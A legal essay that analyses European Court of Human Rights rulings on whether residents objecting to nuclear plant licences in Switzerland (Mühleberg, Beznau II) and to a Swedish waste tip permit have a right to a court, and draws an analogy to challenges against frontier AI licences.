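# Remote nuclear accident risk at the European Court of Human Rights and challenges to frontier AI licences

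## The right to a court and the people who challenge a licence

In Switzerland in the 1990s, a company needed a licence from the Federal Council, the Swiss government, to keep running a nuclear power plant. Nearby residents could file objections. The Federal Council decided on both the application and the objections, and Swiss law allowed no appeal to a court. Residents near two plants, Mühleberg and Beznau II, lost before the Federal Council and complained to the European Court of Human Rights that no court had heard their case.

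The applicants also lost at the European Court of Human Rights. In *Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997) and *Athanassoglou and Others v. Switzerland* (2000), the Court held that they had no right to a court under the European Convention on Human Rights because they had not shown that they personally faced a serious, specific and imminent danger.

Both rulings are about who may take a dispute over a licence to court. The Court did not find in either case that the plant was safe, or decide whether Switzerland had met its separate duty to protect the residents' lives. Someone who fails at this stage learns only that Article 6 of the Convention, the fair-hearing guarantee, does not entitle her to a court.

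People who object to the licensing of frontier AI, or who want to force a state to require it, could meet the same obstacle. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier AI licence is the official permission a company needs to train, deploy or sell such a model. An accident with one of these models would share two legally important features with a reactor accident: nobody can say when it will happen, and it threatens no particular person. To prevent one, opponents would have to bring an anticipatory claim, meaning a claim made before any harm has happened.

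### The Convention and its Court

The Convention is a 1950 treaty that binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the European Union. The Court sits in Strasbourg and hears complaints that one of these states has broken the treaty, normally after the applicant has tried the remedies available in that state. It can find a violation and order the state to pay money, but it does not grant or cancel licences.

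Until the late 1990s, a complaint went first to the European Commission of Human Rights, a separate body from the European Commission in Brussels. The Commission decided whether the complaint was admissible, gave an opinion on whether the state had violated the Convention, and could refer the case to the Court. Protocol No. 11, an amending treaty in force since November 1998, replaced this system with a single full-time Court. Both Swiss cases began under the old system, so each has a Commission opinion as well as a judgment. Most judgments come from a Chamber of a few judges. Both Swiss cases were decided by the Grand Chamber, the Court's largest formation, whose judgments carry the most authority.

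Article 6 § 1 entitles everyone to a fair hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal "in the determination of his civil rights and obligations". The Court has long read this as including a right of access to a tribunal, since a fair hearing is worth little to a person who cannot obtain one. But people who challenge a licence have these rights only if the proceedings determine their civil rights or obligations, which is the deciding question in the licence cases.

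### A well beside a rubbish tip

*Zander v. Sweden* (1993), a much smaller dispute, shows how the Court decides whether they apply. The applicants, Lennhart and Gunny Zander, owned a property in Gryta, Västerås, next to a tip where the company VAFAB took in household and industrial waste. In 1979 refuse containing cyanide was found on the tip, and tests showed excessive cyanide in water from a nearby well. In October 1983 further tests showed excessive cyanide in six more wells, including the Zanders'. The authorities banned the use of the water, and the municipality supplied drinking water until February 1985, when it stopped because the National Food Agency had recommended raising the cyanide limit from 0.01 to 0.1 mg per litre.

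In July 1986 VAFAB applied to renew its permit and expand. The Zanders and other landowners asked the national Licensing Board to make free drinking water a condition of the permit. The Board refused. It thought a water connection between the tip and the wells was unlikely, and it considered such a general measure unreasonable even if some risk of pollution remained. But it required regular analysis of the wells and obliged VAFAB to arrange a water supply if the results ever gave reason to suspect pollution from the tip. The Zanders appealed to the Swedish government, the final level of appeal, and lost in March 1988.

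No court could review that decision. A statute that opened a number of government decisions to review by the Supreme Administrative Court came into force on 1 June 1988, about eleven weeks too late for the Zanders, and did not apply retroactively. According to *Environmental Protection as a Fundamental Right in Sweden*, their case was part of a litigation strategy by the environmental organisation Miljöcentrum and the lawyer Staffan Michelson, who chose to challenge the Swedish procedure in Strasbourg.

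### The four questions under Article 6

In the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 6 of the Convention* (2024), the Registry, the Court's permanent staff, reduces the test to four questions. To meet the test, the applicant needs a yes to all four.

National law must, at least arguably, recognise the right in question, whether or not the Convention also protects it. In its guide to environmental cases, the Registry of the European Court of Human Rights (2025) therefore treats domestic law as the primary consideration. It was not obvious that Swedish law gave the Zanders such a right. Section 5 of Sweden's Environment Protection Act of 1969 required anyone who ran a hazardous activity to take precautions, but it did not specify who was to benefit, and Sweden argued that neighbours had no entitlement to protection from this kind of risk. The Court looked at how the statute worked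 in practice. Owners of adjacent land could ask the Board for precautions under section 5 and appeal if it refused, and the Board had itself imposed a conditional duty to supply the well owners with water. This was enough to establish an arguable entitlement to protection against pollution of the well, and the Zanders did not have to prove that a Swedish court would have agreed with them.

Next, the right must be "civil". The word has its own meaning under the Convention, so a state cannot avoid Article 6 by classing a statute as public law or by giving the decision to an administrative body. Sweden made a similar argument, that the 1969 Act served mainly the general public interest while a different statute, of 1986, dealt with compensation between private parties. The Court looked at what the Zanders stood to lose. Drinking the water from one's own well is part of owning the land, and property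 is clearly a civil right. A neighbour's claim may also rest on the protection of life or physical integrity, as the Swiss residents' claims did. The word "civil" still excludes some claims, and in *Ferrazzini v. Italy* (2001), a tax case, the Court declined to read Article 6 as if the word were missing.

There must also be a genuine and serious dispute. This excludes cases in which a court would have nothing to decide, such as a procedure with no opposing party or an action bound to fail on a known procedural ground. The Zanders contested the Board's view that pollution was unlikely and that their request was unreasonable. The Board had discretion over both matters, but section 5 and general principles of administrative law limited that discretion, so the disagreement could bear on whether the permit's conditions were lawful. In licensing cases, the Court tends to accept that a dispute was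 serious if the authority that issued the licence admitted an objection and gave reasons for dismissing it.

The fourth question, whether the outcome of the proceedings is directly decisive for the right, causes the most trouble. The result itself must settle the right; a tenuous connection or a remote consequence is not enough. In *Zander* the Court found in one sentence that the outcome was directly decisive for the couple's entitlement to protection against pollution of their well. The finding is easy to follow because, under section 22 of Sweden's 1969 Act, nobody could order a permit holder to take precautions beyond those in the permit, with exceptions that did not matter here. If the Zanders could not get a water supply written into VAFAB's permit, they could not get it as a precaution and would have had to wait for damage and sue for compensation.

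The Court reached the opposite result in *Ünver v. Turkey* (2000). A local resident wanted a building permit annulled, in particular to preserve the natural beauty of the site. He had never told the Turkish courts that the development reduced the value of his own property. The Court held that the proceedings were not directly decisive for his rights.

All nine judges in *Zander* found a violation of Article 6. Once the Court had decided that the Article applied, little remained in dispute, because Sweden admitted that no court could have reviewed the government's decision. Each of the Zanders received 30,000 kronor for the lack of judicial review, and they recovered most of the costs of their Strasbourg case. The Court did not decide whether the tip had polluted the well or whether the Board should have granted the condition, because those were questions for a Swedish court.

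### How far a claim about risk can go

The Zanders won without having to prove to the Court that the tip was polluting their water. The Board had thought such pollution unlikely, and the Zanders' request concerned what an expanded tip might do later, so their claim was in substance anticipatory.

Sweden warned the Court that states might have to create "a multitude of comprehensive court remedies" for large numbers of people complaining about potential as well as actual damage, at far greater cost than the existing permit procedure. The Court did not reply directly to this argument in its judgment.

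In *Zander*, tests had already found excessive cyanide in the couple's own well, and the pollution they feared could plausibly reach a handful of identifiable households through the groundwater. The Court gave the directly decisive requirement only one sentence, so it is hard to tell how much these facts counted, and it would be a mistake to read the case as authority that any risk is enough. A reactor accident is far less likely in any given year than seepage from a tip, but it would be far worse and would affect a whole district at once.

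### Article 13 and the arguable claim

The Swiss residents also relied on Article 13, which entitles everyone whose Convention rights "are violated" to an effective remedy before a national authority. Article 13 covers rights in the Convention itself, such as the right to life in Article 2 or respect for private and family life in Article 8, whereas Article 6 covers civil rights under national law. Unlike Article 6, Article 13 does not require a court, provided that the national authority can deal effectively with the complaint.

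Read literally, Article 13 is circular, because a person would have to establish a violation before she could demand a body to hear her complaint about it. The European Court of Human Rights avoids this by requiring a remedy for every arguable claim, meaning one tenable enough to deserve an answer whether or not it would succeed. The Court applied this rule in *Boyle and Rice v. the United Kingdom*, a case about British prisoners. Judge De Meyer (1988) objected, writing that a remedy should in principle be open to everyone who believes, for whatever reason, that the state has violated one of his fundamental rights.

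De Meyer had a point, because deciding whether a claim is arguable requires a first look at its merits, and that look is part of what the remedy is for. But without some filter, a state would have to provide proceedings even for baseless complaints, and the Court has kept the arguability requirement.

"Arguable" applies to different claims under Articles 6 and 13. Article 6 requires an arguable claim that national law recognises the right, while Article 13 requires an arguable claim that the state has violated a Convention right. The owner of a contaminated well might easily meet the Article 6 test by pointing to a statute, yet have a weak case that the state had violated her right to life.

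### Victims and claims in the general interest

To have standing in Strasbourg, an applicant must also claim to be the victim of a violation of the Convention (Article 34, or Article 25 in the older cases). In *Balmer-Schafroth*, the European Court of Human Rights repeated that a victim is a person directly affected by the act or omission. She need not have suffered any damage, which is relevant only when the Court considers compensation. Anticipatory claims depend on this rule, which allows a resident to complain that the state denied her a court even though no accident has happened.

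An applicant cannot bring an *actio popularis*, a claim in the general interest by someone whom the matter does not personally affect. *Guidelines addressing environmental protection cases through human rights lenses* (Kwiędacz-Palosz, 2026), a Council of Europe handbook for practising lawyers, explains that the Convention protects individuals and not the environment in the abstract, so applicants have to show how environmental damage interferes with their own rights. A chemist in Stockholm with no property near Gryta might believe, correctly, that Sweden regulated its tips badly, and might understand cyanide far better than the Zanders did. But her complaint would be about Swedish environmental policy, because the Board's permit would not have affected any right of hers.

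Article 6 has a similar limit. According to the Registry's environmental guide, proceedings that serve only to protect the environment as a public good do not concern a civil right. A public purpose does not exclude a case from Article 6, however, if the proceedings are also directly decisive for somebody's own rights. The Court is also more flexible with environmental associations because they help defend causes before national authorities and courts.

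Victim status and the directly decisive requirement both concern how closely a decision affects the applicant, but a person can satisfy the first without satisfying the second. In the Mühleberg case, the Court accepted unanimously that the residents were victims. It also accepted that Swiss law recognised their right and that their dispute was genuine and serious. A majority of the judges still found the connection between the licence and the residents' physical safety too tenuous for Article 6 to apply.

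## Mühleberg and the Balmer-Schafroth judgment of 1997

Mühleberg, a nuclear power plant in the canton of Bern, started up in 1971 and ran on temporary licences. The first ones lasted six months, and in 1985 the Federal Council granted one for seven years. On 9 November 1990 the operating company, Bernische Kraftwerke AG, applied for a licence with no end date and for permission to raise output by 10%.

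Experts already disagreed about the plant's safety. *Geschichte des Atomkraftwerks Mühleberg*, a University of Bern chronicle (Ackermann, Berclaz and colleagues, 2025), reports that a local association had presented a report by the Öko-Institut, an environmental research institute in Darmstadt, Germany. The institute thought the containment was too small and doubted the welds of the pressure vessel and the reliability of the emergency shutdown system. It argued that these weaknesses, together with the plant's age, made a core meltdown more likely. The company and the federal energy ministry rejected the report, and a public discussion between the institute's experts and the government's ended without agreement.

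The Federal Energy Office received more than 28,000 objections to the application. About 21,000 came from Germany and Austria, and over 99% were photocopies. The ten people who later took their case to Strasbourg filed theirs on 4 March 1991. They owned or rented homes in Wileroltigen, Detligen and Gümmenen, villages four to five kilometres from the reactor and inside zone 1, the innermost emergency planning area. They attached expert opinions and asked the Federal Council to refuse the licence and close the plant immediately and permanently.

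The residents relied on section 5 of the Nuclear Energy Act of 1959, which obliged the Council to refuse a licence, or attach conditions to it, where necessary to protect people, other people's property or important rights. They argued that Mühleberg had serious, irreparable construction defects, that it fell short of current safety standards, and that its condition made an accident more likely than usual. They added that the decision could lead to a complaint under Article 6 because no court could review it.

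On 14 December 1992 the Federal Council dismissed all the objections. It allowed the 10% increase and licensed the plant until 31 December 2002, on conditions that included limits on radioactive substances, technical improvements and regular safety reports. It accepted that plants from the early 1970s no longer met current technical standards, but thought that maintenance and modernisation could keep them safe. It accepted that people in zone 1 were entitled to object, but held that the objectors in Germany and Austria were not, because they lived too far away.

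### The Commission finds a violation

The residents applied to Strasbourg in June 1993. In *Balmer-Schafroth and Nine Others v. Switzerland* (1995), the European Commission of Human Rights declared the application admissible. Following *Zander*, it held in one sentence that the outcome was directly decisive for the residents' entitlement to protection against the effects of the plant. It considered the right "civil" because the claim related to the use of their homes. Switzerland had argued that the plant posed no direct risk to the applicants' health, but the Commission did not ask them to show that it did.

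In April 1996 the European Commission of Human Rights found a violation of Article 6 by 16 votes to 12. The main issue in its report, *Balmer-Schafroth and Nine Others v. Switzerland* (1996), was whether another Swiss court could have heard the residents. The Civil Code let people sue a neighbouring landowner who harmed or threatened them by abusing his property rights, and expropriation law offered compensation for lost property rights. The majority thought neither was enough. The Swiss Federal Court, the country's highest court, had held that only the licensing procedure could deal with nuclear safety, so a judge in those other proceedings could have assessed a house's loss of value but not whether the reactor should run.

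Six of the dissenters thought a compensation claim would have satisfied Article 6, since a court would have had to look at the health hazards before awarding anything. The other six thought Article 6 did not apply, because the decision was political. No member of the Commission relied on the absence of an imminent danger.

### What the residents won in the Grand Chamber

On 26 August 1997, in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997), the Grand Chamber reached the opposite result, holding by twelve votes to eight that Article 6 did not apply. But it agreed with the residents on almost everything before the last step of its reasoning.

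Switzerland first objected that the applicants were not victims, because the consequences of the alleged violations were too remote to affect them directly and personally. The Court unanimously rejected this objection because the Federal Council had itself admitted the applicants' objections, which was enough to make them victims. Fourteen paragraphs later, the Court returned to remoteness when it considered whether the outcome of the proceedings was directly decisive for the right the applicants relied on, and it ruled for Switzerland on that point.

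The Court then had to identify the right at stake. The Commission had treated the dispute as one about property. The Court looked at what the residents had asked of the Federal Council and noted that they had never claimed a loss for which they wanted compensation. It described the right as one to adequate protection of their physical integrity against the risks of nuclear energy. Swiss law recognised this right in section 5 and in the constitutional right to life.

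The Court's recognition of a right to physical integrity was a win for the residents, but describing their claim that way may have weakened it. A nearby reactor can lower a house's value even if it never fails, so a property claim could have pointed to a present effect. A claim about physical integrity depends much more on a possible accident. The Court did not answer Switzerland's argument that a right to physical integrity was not "civil".

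The residents had been parties to the licence proceedings with the same procedural rights as the company, whose economic rights were plainly at stake. They also argued that Article 6 therefore covered the proceedings as a whole. The Court did not reply to this argument and asked instead whether the outcome was decisive for the residents' own rights. On that approach, an operator who loses a licence may be entitled to a court while neighbours who oppose the same licence are not.

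Before the final step, the parties mainly argued over whether there was a genuine and serious dispute. Switzerland said that the questions were technical and hardly legal, and that even if judges had the time and knowledge to answer them, the moral and political responsibility lay with the government alone. It compared the licence to the nuclear moratorium that Swiss voters had approved in September 1990, and warned that democratic debate would lose its meaning if a court had the last word on every decision affecting somebody's finances. The residents replied that courts assess technical risks every day, in cases about buildings or hazardous factories, with the help of impartial experts.

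The Court sided with the residents and had no doubt that the dispute was genuine and serious. In paragraph 37 it accepted that the data were very complex, but said that the Federal Council had needed them only to check whether the company met the legal conditions. The Council had itself stated that an applicant who met all those conditions was entitled to a licence. To the extent that the Council was checking compliance, its decision was "more akin to a judicial act than to a general policy decision".

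### Paragraph 40

Only the "directly decisive" requirement remained, and the Court dealt with it in one paragraph. It said the residents had tried to prove that the plant had technical defects and that the resulting danger to the population and the environment in general needed to be reduced. It found that they had not established a direct link between the plant's operating conditions and their own right, because they had not shown that they personally faced the necessary kind of danger, which had to be "not only serious but also specific and, above all, imminent".

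The Court said that without such a danger, the effects on the population of any measures the Federal Council might have ordered "remained hypothetical". Neither the dangers nor the remedies were probable enough to make the outcome directly decisive for the right, and the connection between the decision and that right was "too tenuous and remote".

The Court thus found that the residents had shown neither the necessary danger nor that what they asked for would make a difference to them. It cited no earlier case for the wording about danger, and its reasoning does not mention *Zander*, on which the Commission had relied.

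The standard of proof the residents had to meet is also unclear. An arguable claim was enough to establish the right, but they had to "show" the danger. The Court did not say how probable an accident had to be, or whether to judge that probability at the date of the objection, the licence or the Strasbourg judgment. The residents had written their objection for a Swiss statute that required protection where necessary and did not mention imminence, so they could hardly have known in 1991 that they would need evidence of an imminent danger.

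### What the four words add

"Serious" most naturally refers to the size of the harm. A release of radiation that kills people or makes villages uninhabitable is clearly serious, and the phrase "not only serious" suggests that the residents did not lose on this point, although the Court did not say so. The French text, reprinted in *Arrêt Balmer-Schafroth et autres* (1997) in JAAC, Switzerland's official reporter of administrative decisions, has *menace sérieuse*, and a serious threat can also mean a credible one. If the Court meant it that way, "serious" already requires some degree of probability, and it is less clear that the residents met that requirement.

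"Specific" is *précise* in French, and the reporter's German headnote uses *bestimmt*, or definite. The word probably means that the danger must have an identified source, since "personally" already covers the identified target. On that reading, the applicant has to say what is wrong with the plant and how the fault could lead to an accident that reaches her, and a general statement that reactors sometimes fail would not be enough.

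On this reading, the residents had at least some evidence. The Öko-Institut had named particular weak points, and inspectors had known since 1990 of cracks in the core shroud, a steel cylinder around the reactor core. Ackermann and colleagues report that an inspection found the cracks had grown in 1996–97, and that a German consultant then agreed with the Swiss regulator that they would not prevent the reactor from shutting down or cooling. A crack is a specific defect, but experts may still disagree about whether it is dangerous. The Court did not discuss the cracks or the particular defects identified in the expert opinions, so it is unclear what further detail it wanted.

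"Imminent" ordinarily means about to happen, and the words "above all" make it the most important of the four. A reactor has a small chance of an accident on every day it runs, and outsiders such as residents can rarely tell that one is close. The German headnote uses *unmittelbar*, which can mean "immediate" but also "direct", with no intermediate step. A danger could be direct without being near in time, for instance if a single component failure would be enough to cause a release. But the headnote is only a Swiss summary, and both authentic versions, English and French, use "imminent".

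If "imminent" has its ordinary meaning, the requirement is poorly suited to the procedure the residents wanted. The Federal Council took 21 months to decide on their objections, and the licence had run for nearly half its term when the Strasbourg judgment came. A person who could prove in March 1991 that the reactor was about to fail would have needed an emergency order, because an ordinary appeal against the licence would probably have come too late. The imminence requirement therefore excludes dangers that are real but not yet close, which are the ones ordinary review is most useful against.

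*Risk Regulation and the European Convention on Human Rights* (Seminara, 2017) quotes a related criticism by the French legal scholar Elisabeth Lambert-Abdelgawad, who called imminence foreign to the precautionary principle, the idea that authorities may have to act against a grave risk before the science is settled. The Court often treats scientific disagreement as an obstacle to precaution, when it ought to be a reason for it. The criticism is fair as a matter of policy, but it does not show that the Court misread Article 6, which contains no precautionary principle and refers only to the "determination" of civil rights.

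"Personally" distinguishes the applicant from the public. The residents had spoken of danger to the population and the environment in general, but the Court asked whether they themselves were in danger. The word could mean merely that the danger must reach the applicant, or that it must affect her more than other people. The applicants lived in zone 1, which the Federal Council had thought sufficient for a right to object and the Court had thought sufficient for victim status, so it would be odd if living there did not count at all towards showing personal danger. The residents probably failed because living in zone 1 could not establish the other elements, but the Court dealt with all four in one sentence and did not say which of them the residents had met.

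### The hypothetical remedy

The finding about remedies has attracted less attention than the one about imminence, although it could defeat a claim by itself. A resident might prove that a weld will fail within a year but be unable to show that the only measure the authority can order, an extra safety report, would protect her.

The Mühleberg residents were not in this position. They had asked for closure, the most effective measure available against an accident in an operating reactor. The Court nevertheless called the effects of possible measures hypothetical on the ground that the residents had not shown the danger, so here its second finding followed from its first.

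Whether that is convincing depends on what counts as an effect. If a resident had, to use an invented figure, a one in 10,000 chance of being injured by the reactor during the ten years of the licence, refusing the licence would certainly remove that chance. But in 9,999 cases out of 10,000, she would not have been injured even if the licence had been granted. The Court seems to have counted only injuries avoided. Safety regulators normally count the reduced risk as a benefit too, and so did the Federal Council when it required technical improvements as a condition of this licence.

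The question did not arise in the same way in *Zander*. If the Licensing Board had granted the landowners free drinking water, they would have had it whether or not the tip ever polluted their wells. This difference would have been a better reason for distinguishing *Zander* than any the Court gave.

In paragraph 33 the Court defined the right as one to adequate protection from the *risks* of nuclear energy. The licence decision settled what protection the residents would get, and under the Federal Court's case-law no other procedure could examine the plant's safety. The outcome therefore looks directly decisive for a right to protection from risk, much as it did for the Zanders, who could get precautions only through the permit. In paragraph 40 the Court still spoke of protection, but in effect it asked whether the decision would determine if anyone was injured. That test is much harder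 to meet, and the Court did not explain the change.

### Trechsel and the claim that licensing is politics

The *Dissenting Opinion of Mr. S. Trechsel* (Trechsel, 1996), joined by five colleagues, had already offered a simpler way to reject the case at the Commission stage. Trechsel admitted that, on a narrow view, the residents' complaint was hard to distinguish from earlier cases in which Article 6 had applied. But he argued that nuclear power was a matter of national importance and heated public debate. The plants supplied much of the country's energy with relatively little ecological harm, and an accident could have effects hundreds or thousands of kilometres away, as Chernobyl had shown. He thought it artificial to call a decision of this scale a determination of the neighbours' civil rights, and he considered energy policy a matter for the democratic process.

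He gave the example of a government planning military action against a neighbouring country. Even though it might be possible to identify areas where damage to life and property was very probable, he argued, the people living there surely could not ask a court to decide whether the action was lawful. He accepted that Article 6 could apply to some disputes about nuclear plants, and that a property owner who regarded the plant as a partial expropriation had access to a court under Swiss law. But the basic decision to let the plant continue operating could stay with the political authorities.

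Trechsel's military example is weak because he mentioned no statute that sets conditions for going to war and allows people near the border to file objections, as Swiss law did for nuclear licences and people living near the plant. Without such a law, the people in his example would fail at the first question under Article 6, which is whether national law arguably recognises their right. The example therefore doesn't show how Article 6 applies to people whose right is arguably recognised.

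Paragraph 37 is a more direct answer. If a company that meets the legal conditions is entitled to its licence, the Federal Council is not making energy policy when it decides on the application. Twelve judges reached Trechsel's result but rejected the main premise of his argument.

It is less certain that paragraph 37 describes what the Federal Council did. *KSA-Gutachten zum Atomkraftwerk Mühleberg* (Strahm, 1993), a parliamentary question printed with the government's reply, contains the conclusions of the federal nuclear safety commission. The commission saw no reason to refuse an unlimited licence and thought the plant would still satisfy the Nuclear Energy Act with 10% more output. But doses and risk would rise slightly more than in proportion to output, so whether to approve the increase was a matter of discretion even for specialists, and the commission's members were divided.

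The Federal Council then approved the increase but limited the licence to ten years. According to Ackermann and colleagues, it justified the decision by Switzerland's growing dependence on others for energy. It had also weighed minor effects on the river Aare against the public interest in electricity. These are policy considerations, and to that extent Trechsel described the decision more accurately than the majority did.

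Trechsel's conclusion still does not follow. The Licensing Board in *Zander* also had discretion, and Article 6 applied because the law limited that discretion. Nor had any vote settled the residents' complaint. In 1990, Swiss voters approved a ten-year moratorium on new plants and rejected a phase-out. In February 1992, 51.4% of voters in the canton of Bern opposed the unlimited licence and the increase in output, in a consultative ballot that did not bind the Federal Council. Trechsel could argue that energy is a national matter that one canton should not decide, but neither vote decided whether Mühleberg's containment and welds satisfied section 5.

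The choice between Trechsel's reasoning and the majority's matters for later applicants because, under the majority's paragraph 40, better evidence could in principle change the result. If licensing a reactor is a political act, as Trechsel reasoned, no evidence can get the neighbours a court hearing, even if the reactor is about to fail.

### Pettiti and the iodine tablets

Seven of the eight dissenting judges signed the *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Pettiti*. In it, Pettiti (1997) complained that the majority had not explained why the residents should have to prove an imminent danger before they could go to court, and he asked whether the local population would have to be irradiated first. The residents wanted a court to decide how great the danger was and how much of it fell on them.

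In his view, a genuine and serious dispute and "a likelihood of risk and damage" were enough for Article 6 to apply. The Court had applied it to much smaller disputes about planning permission and licences, and he argued that if it covered quarries, motorways and waste sites, it should apply all the more to nuclear plants. He pointed out that even the Federal Council had not found the connection too tenuous, and that several European states already allowed courts to review nuclear licences.

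The circularity weakens the majority's reasoning but does not defeat it. Courts often have to look at the facts to decide whether they have jurisdiction, and they can fairly ask an applicant for some evidence at that stage. But in *Balmer-Schafroth* the Court asked for so much that a resident who could prove a serious, specific and imminent danger would already have proved most of what she needed to win on the merits.

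Pettiti's most useful evidence came from the residents' memorial to the Court. The authorities had given iodine tablets in advance to everyone in zone 1, including the applicants. The tablets reduce the body's absorption of radioactivity if taken in time. People further away would get tablets only after an incident, because the authorities expected to have time to distribute them then. The residents inferred that the authorities were planning for accidents that would affect only the immediate neighbourhood, and that in a larger accident the danger would reach zone 1 earlier and with less warning.

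This is good evidence that the residents were "personally" exposed, because the state had treated them as more exposed than other people, which the majority did not mention. It also helps a little to show that the danger was "specific", since the emergency plans assumed particular kinds of accident. It does not establish that the danger was imminent, because the tablets show that harm could quickly follow an accident, not that an accident was near. Authorities commonly prepare for emergencies they consider very unlikely.

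Other parts of the opinion are less persuasive. Pettiti relied on *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), a case about secret surveillance, to argue that potential danger can be enough, but he cited it on who counts as a potential victim, an issue the residents had already won. He also stressed that nuclear dangers cross borders and that fallout from Chernobyl was still affecting western Europe. This strengthens the case for supervision, but it also makes the neighbours' position less distinct from that of the 21,000 objectors in Germany and Austria, and it leaves open why those objectors should not have access to a court too. The best limit available to him was the one in Swiss law, which gave people in zone 1 the right to object.

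Pettiti also attacked paragraph 37, arguing that the Federal Council was part of the executive and could not be called a judicial body. But the majority had said only that the Council's *decision* resembled a judicial act, because it applied legal conditions to facts. That helps the residents, since a court can review a decision of this kind. Pettiti would have done better to accept the paragraph and ask why it did not affect the result.

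### Foighel and the conditions laid down by law

The eighth dissenter, Judge Isi Foighel, agreed with Pettiti in principle and added a short opinion. In his view, the decision to use nuclear energy, and to grant or renew licences within the legal framework, was a political choice that belonged to the government and fell outside Article 6. But whether the government had complied with the conditions in the statute was a legal question, and nothing in the Convention or the case-law prevented a court from reviewing it. As he understood the residents, they had been careful to ask only for that review.

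Foighel left more to the government than Pettiti did. Pettiti thought that only the original decision to use nuclear power was political and that courts should be able to scrutinise every licence. Foighel thought that the decision to grant a licence was also political, provided it stayed within the law.

His distinction fits the Mühleberg facts fairly well. A court could have examined whether the containment and the emergency shutdown system met the requirements of section 5 without deciding the question that divided the safety commission, which was whether to accept a small additional risk that the law permitted. Judges would not have had to choose Switzerland's energy supply. The residents had demanded immediate and permanent closure, which sounds like more than a check on legality, but they did so on the ground that the plant did not satisfy the law. A court could have reviewed that ground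 without ordering closure itself.

Foighel was wrong, however, to say that the majority had drawn no such distinction. They drew almost the same one in paragraph 37, contrasting the review of statutory requirements with the moratorium. They used it to decide that the dispute was genuine and serious, and then decided the case on a different point. To answer paragraph 40, Foighel would have needed to argue that the residents had a right to have the statutory conditions applied, so that a ruling on those conditions would settle that right whether or not an accident was near. The majority's description of the right as one to adequate protection from risk would have supported this argument, but neither dissent made it explicitly.

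### One sentence on Article 13

The residents had also complained that they had no effective remedy for violations of their rights to life and to respect for private life. Of the Commission's 28 members, 27 had thought this raised no separate issue, because Article 6 applied and its stricter guarantees absorbed those of Article 13.

That reason was no longer available once the European Court of Human Rights had held that Article 6 did not apply. In its place, the Court gave a single sentence saying that it reached "the same conclusion" on Article 13, again by twelve votes to eight. Pettiti rightly objected that the reasoning on one article could not simply be transferred to the other. Article 13 has no directly decisive requirement, and the Court never asked whether the residents had an arguable claim under it. A danger too remote for Article 6 may also be too remote to make a violation of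 the right to life arguable, but the Court needed to argue that separately.

Switzerland was already planning to change the procedure it had successfully defended. Ackermann and colleagues report that the draft of a completely revised atomic energy law, due for consultation in 1998, would give parties to licence proceedings the access to an independent court that the residents had been denied. In 1998 the Federal Council extended Mühleberg's licence to 2012 under the old rules, and residents complained to Strasbourg again.

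## Beznau II and the Athanassoglou judgment of 2000

When the Grand Chamber decided the Mühleberg case in August 1997, a second Swiss nuclear case was already pending in Strasbourg. It concerned Beznau II, a pressurised water reactor in the canton of Aargau, five kilometres from the German border. The company Nordostschweizerische Kraftwerke (NOK) had run the reactor since 1971. The law and the complaint were the same as in the Mühleberg case. But the Beznau residents could read the Mühleberg judgment before their own case was decided, and they tried to supply the evidence the Court had found missing.

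NOK had applied in December 1991 for a licence with no end date. By the end of April 1992 the Federal Energy Office had received more than 18,400 objections, again mostly photocopies and many from Germany and Austria. The objectors wanted the Federal Council to close the reactor immediately and permanently. They relied on section 5 of the Nuclear Energy Act and on their rights to life, physical integrity and property. They attached a report by the Öko-Institut, whose experts had also criticised Mühleberg.

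On 12 December 1994 the Federal Council dismissed the objections and licensed the reactor until 31 December 2004, subject to conditions. It had examined each technical complaint, from the emergency cooling system to plane crashes, and found no relevant deficiency. It cited two recent additions, an emergency standby and power supply system called NANO and a filtered venting system for the containment. It also cited a probabilistic safety analysis, according to which an accident was unlikely. The Council considered that the constitutional right to life protected people only against deliberate infringements, which did not include running a reactor with appropriate precautions.

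### Fifteen votes to fifteen

Eight environmental associations, including Greenpeace Schweiz, and more than twenty individuals applied to the European Commission of Human Rights in June 1995. In *Greenpeace Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (1997), the Commission admitted the complaints of only twelve people, all living in zone 1. It rejected the complaints of the associations and of the residents of zone 2, which reached up to 20 km from the plant and into Germany, because the Federal Council had not acknowledged their right to object.

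That was a doubtful reading of the Council's decision. According to the Commission's own summary of the facts, the Council had turned away the objectors in Austria but left open the position of the others, because it was enough that some objectors lived in zone 1. The Commission treated this open question as a refusal. As a result, a boundary that the Swiss authorities had drawn to organise alarms and rapid protective measures determined who could complain about the lack of a court.

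In April 1997, the Commission repeated its Mühleberg finding for the twelve remaining applicants, holding that the outcome of the licence proceedings was directly decisive. The Grand Chamber took the opposite view four months later.

In December 1997 the residents submitted a new Öko-Institut report, dated three months after the Mühleberg judgment. In its opinion of April 1998, the Commission divided fifteen to fifteen on Article 6, and the Acting President's casting vote went against the residents. They also lost on Article 13, by sixteen votes to fourteen. The fifteen members who supported them on Article 6 applied the Grand Chamber's test and thought the new report met it by providing sufficient evidence of a specific and immediate danger.

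In *Case of Athanassoglou and Others v. Switzerland* (2000), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights disagreed, holding by twelve votes to five that neither Article 6 nor Article 13 applied. Four of the twelve applicants had withdrawn by then. The Court held no hearing. In October 1999 it had refused, by sixteen votes with one abstention, to order Switzerland to keep the reactor shut after maintenance until the judgment.

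### The experts on each side

In its 1997 report the Öko-Institut argued that the licence still allowed serious defects that the institute had described in 1992 and 1994. It compared Beznau II with newer pressurised water reactors in central Europe and found all the plant's systems for preventing nuclear accidents very seriously flawed by comparison. It said that back-up components were not physically separate or protected from fire, so one fire might disable both a system and its back-up. The institute also criticised the emergency power supply, the containment, and the boron system that has to keep the reactor shut down until it is cold. It considered the plant much more vulnerable than newer ones to a plane crash or to action by third parties.

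The institute then compared how regulators in Europe, the United States and Japan had treated Westinghouse reactors of the same generation, and concluded that Switzerland accepted risks that other countries would no longer tolerate.

The Court preferred the opposing evidence, relying in paragraph 49 on the nuclear safety inspectorate (HSK) and the federal nuclear safety commission (KSA), which had both advised the Federal Council and were independent of NOK. The HSK was administratively part of the Federal Energy Office but worked independently of it on technical questions, while the KSA reported directly to the Federal Council.

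In paragraph 50 the Court added later evidence. Experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency had inspected the plant in November 1995 and found it in "very satisfactory condition", though they recommended further improvements. A second international team had reviewed the HSK's working methods in 1998 and identified good practices that other regulators could follow. In its annual reports, the HSK had rated the plant's condition as good and the 1997 incidents as minor, and NOK had complied with its licence conditions.

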